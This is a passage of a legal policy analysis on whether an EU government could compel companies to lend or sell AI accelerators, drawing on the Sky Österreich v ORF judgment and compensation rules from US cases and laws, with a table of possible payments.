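The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Governments can take property in the public interest if they pay fair compensation, and can regulate its use. They can also restrict business freedom if the restriction is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, helps achieve that aim, goes no further than necessary and avoids an excessive burden. The Charter applies to EU laws and to national laws that implement them. A purely national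 transfer law would have to comply with the country's own constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

The European Court of Justice's *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013) is the most useful precedent. In August 2009 the pay-television company Sky acquired exclusive rights to show Europa League football in Austria. EU law let other channels use short extracts in their news programmes and pay only the additional cost of access to the signal. In December 2010 the Austrian regulator ordered Sky to give the public broadcaster, ORF, that access. MediaLaws reports that the additional cost was zero, so ORF paid nothing.

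The limit on payment was already EU law when Sky signed its contract, so Sky had never acquired a right to charge more and couldn't rely on its right to property. *The freedom to conduct a business and the right to receive information* (2014), a note in an EU law journal, points out that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, thought the right to property did apply.

The judges agreed that the rule restricted Sky's business freedom, since the company could not choose its customer or its price. But they allowed the EU to put the public's access to information first. The extracts could last no more than 90 seconds and appear only in general news programmes, and Sky could still sell the full matches. A higher fee might have stopped some channels from reporting on the matches.

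Under this reasoning, a law that applied only to accelerators bought after it took effect would be easier to defend in court than one that covered existing accelerators, because companies would know about the duty before they invested.

The comparison is much weaker on what the owner loses, because Sky still had the whole match after ORF used its extract, whereas a company that lends 5,000 accelerators can't use them itself. The table applies the payment rules from several cases and laws, none of them written for compute, to a one-year loan of those accelerators at the prices assumed earlier.

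| Payment rule | Where it comes from | Payment to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | *Horne* | $110 million |
| Extra cost, or the company's loss if it needs the machines | *Alabama Power* | $6 million if they would be idle, otherwise $110 million or more |
| At most half the direct cost | US satellite television law | Up to $26 million |
| Additional cost of access | *Sky Österreich* | $6 million if electricity is the only extra cost |

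If the company needed the machines for its own models and valued them at $4 an hour, it would lose about $175 million a year. A payment of $6 million would cover little of that loss. An EU court would probably want a stronger justification than it accepted for football extracts, and would ask why the government couldn't achieve the same aim by buying compute. Buying would be less intrusive, so the government would need evidence that suitable capacity wasn't for sale.

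A compulsory sale that covered the company's costs and a reasonable profit would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. The EU's rules on telecoms networks already let regulators control the price of access. Competition law has stricter tests for ordering a company to supply a rival, but a legislature can create a new duty to supply without meeting them, as long as the duty is proportionate.

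Under EU law, a permit condition would also have to be proportionate, and the government would have to explain how the machine time relates to the permit. A company can refuse a tax break, so the main legal obstacle to offering one may be EU subsidy rules. If the break favours certain companies and could distort trade between EU countries, the government generally needs the European Commission's approval before granting it.
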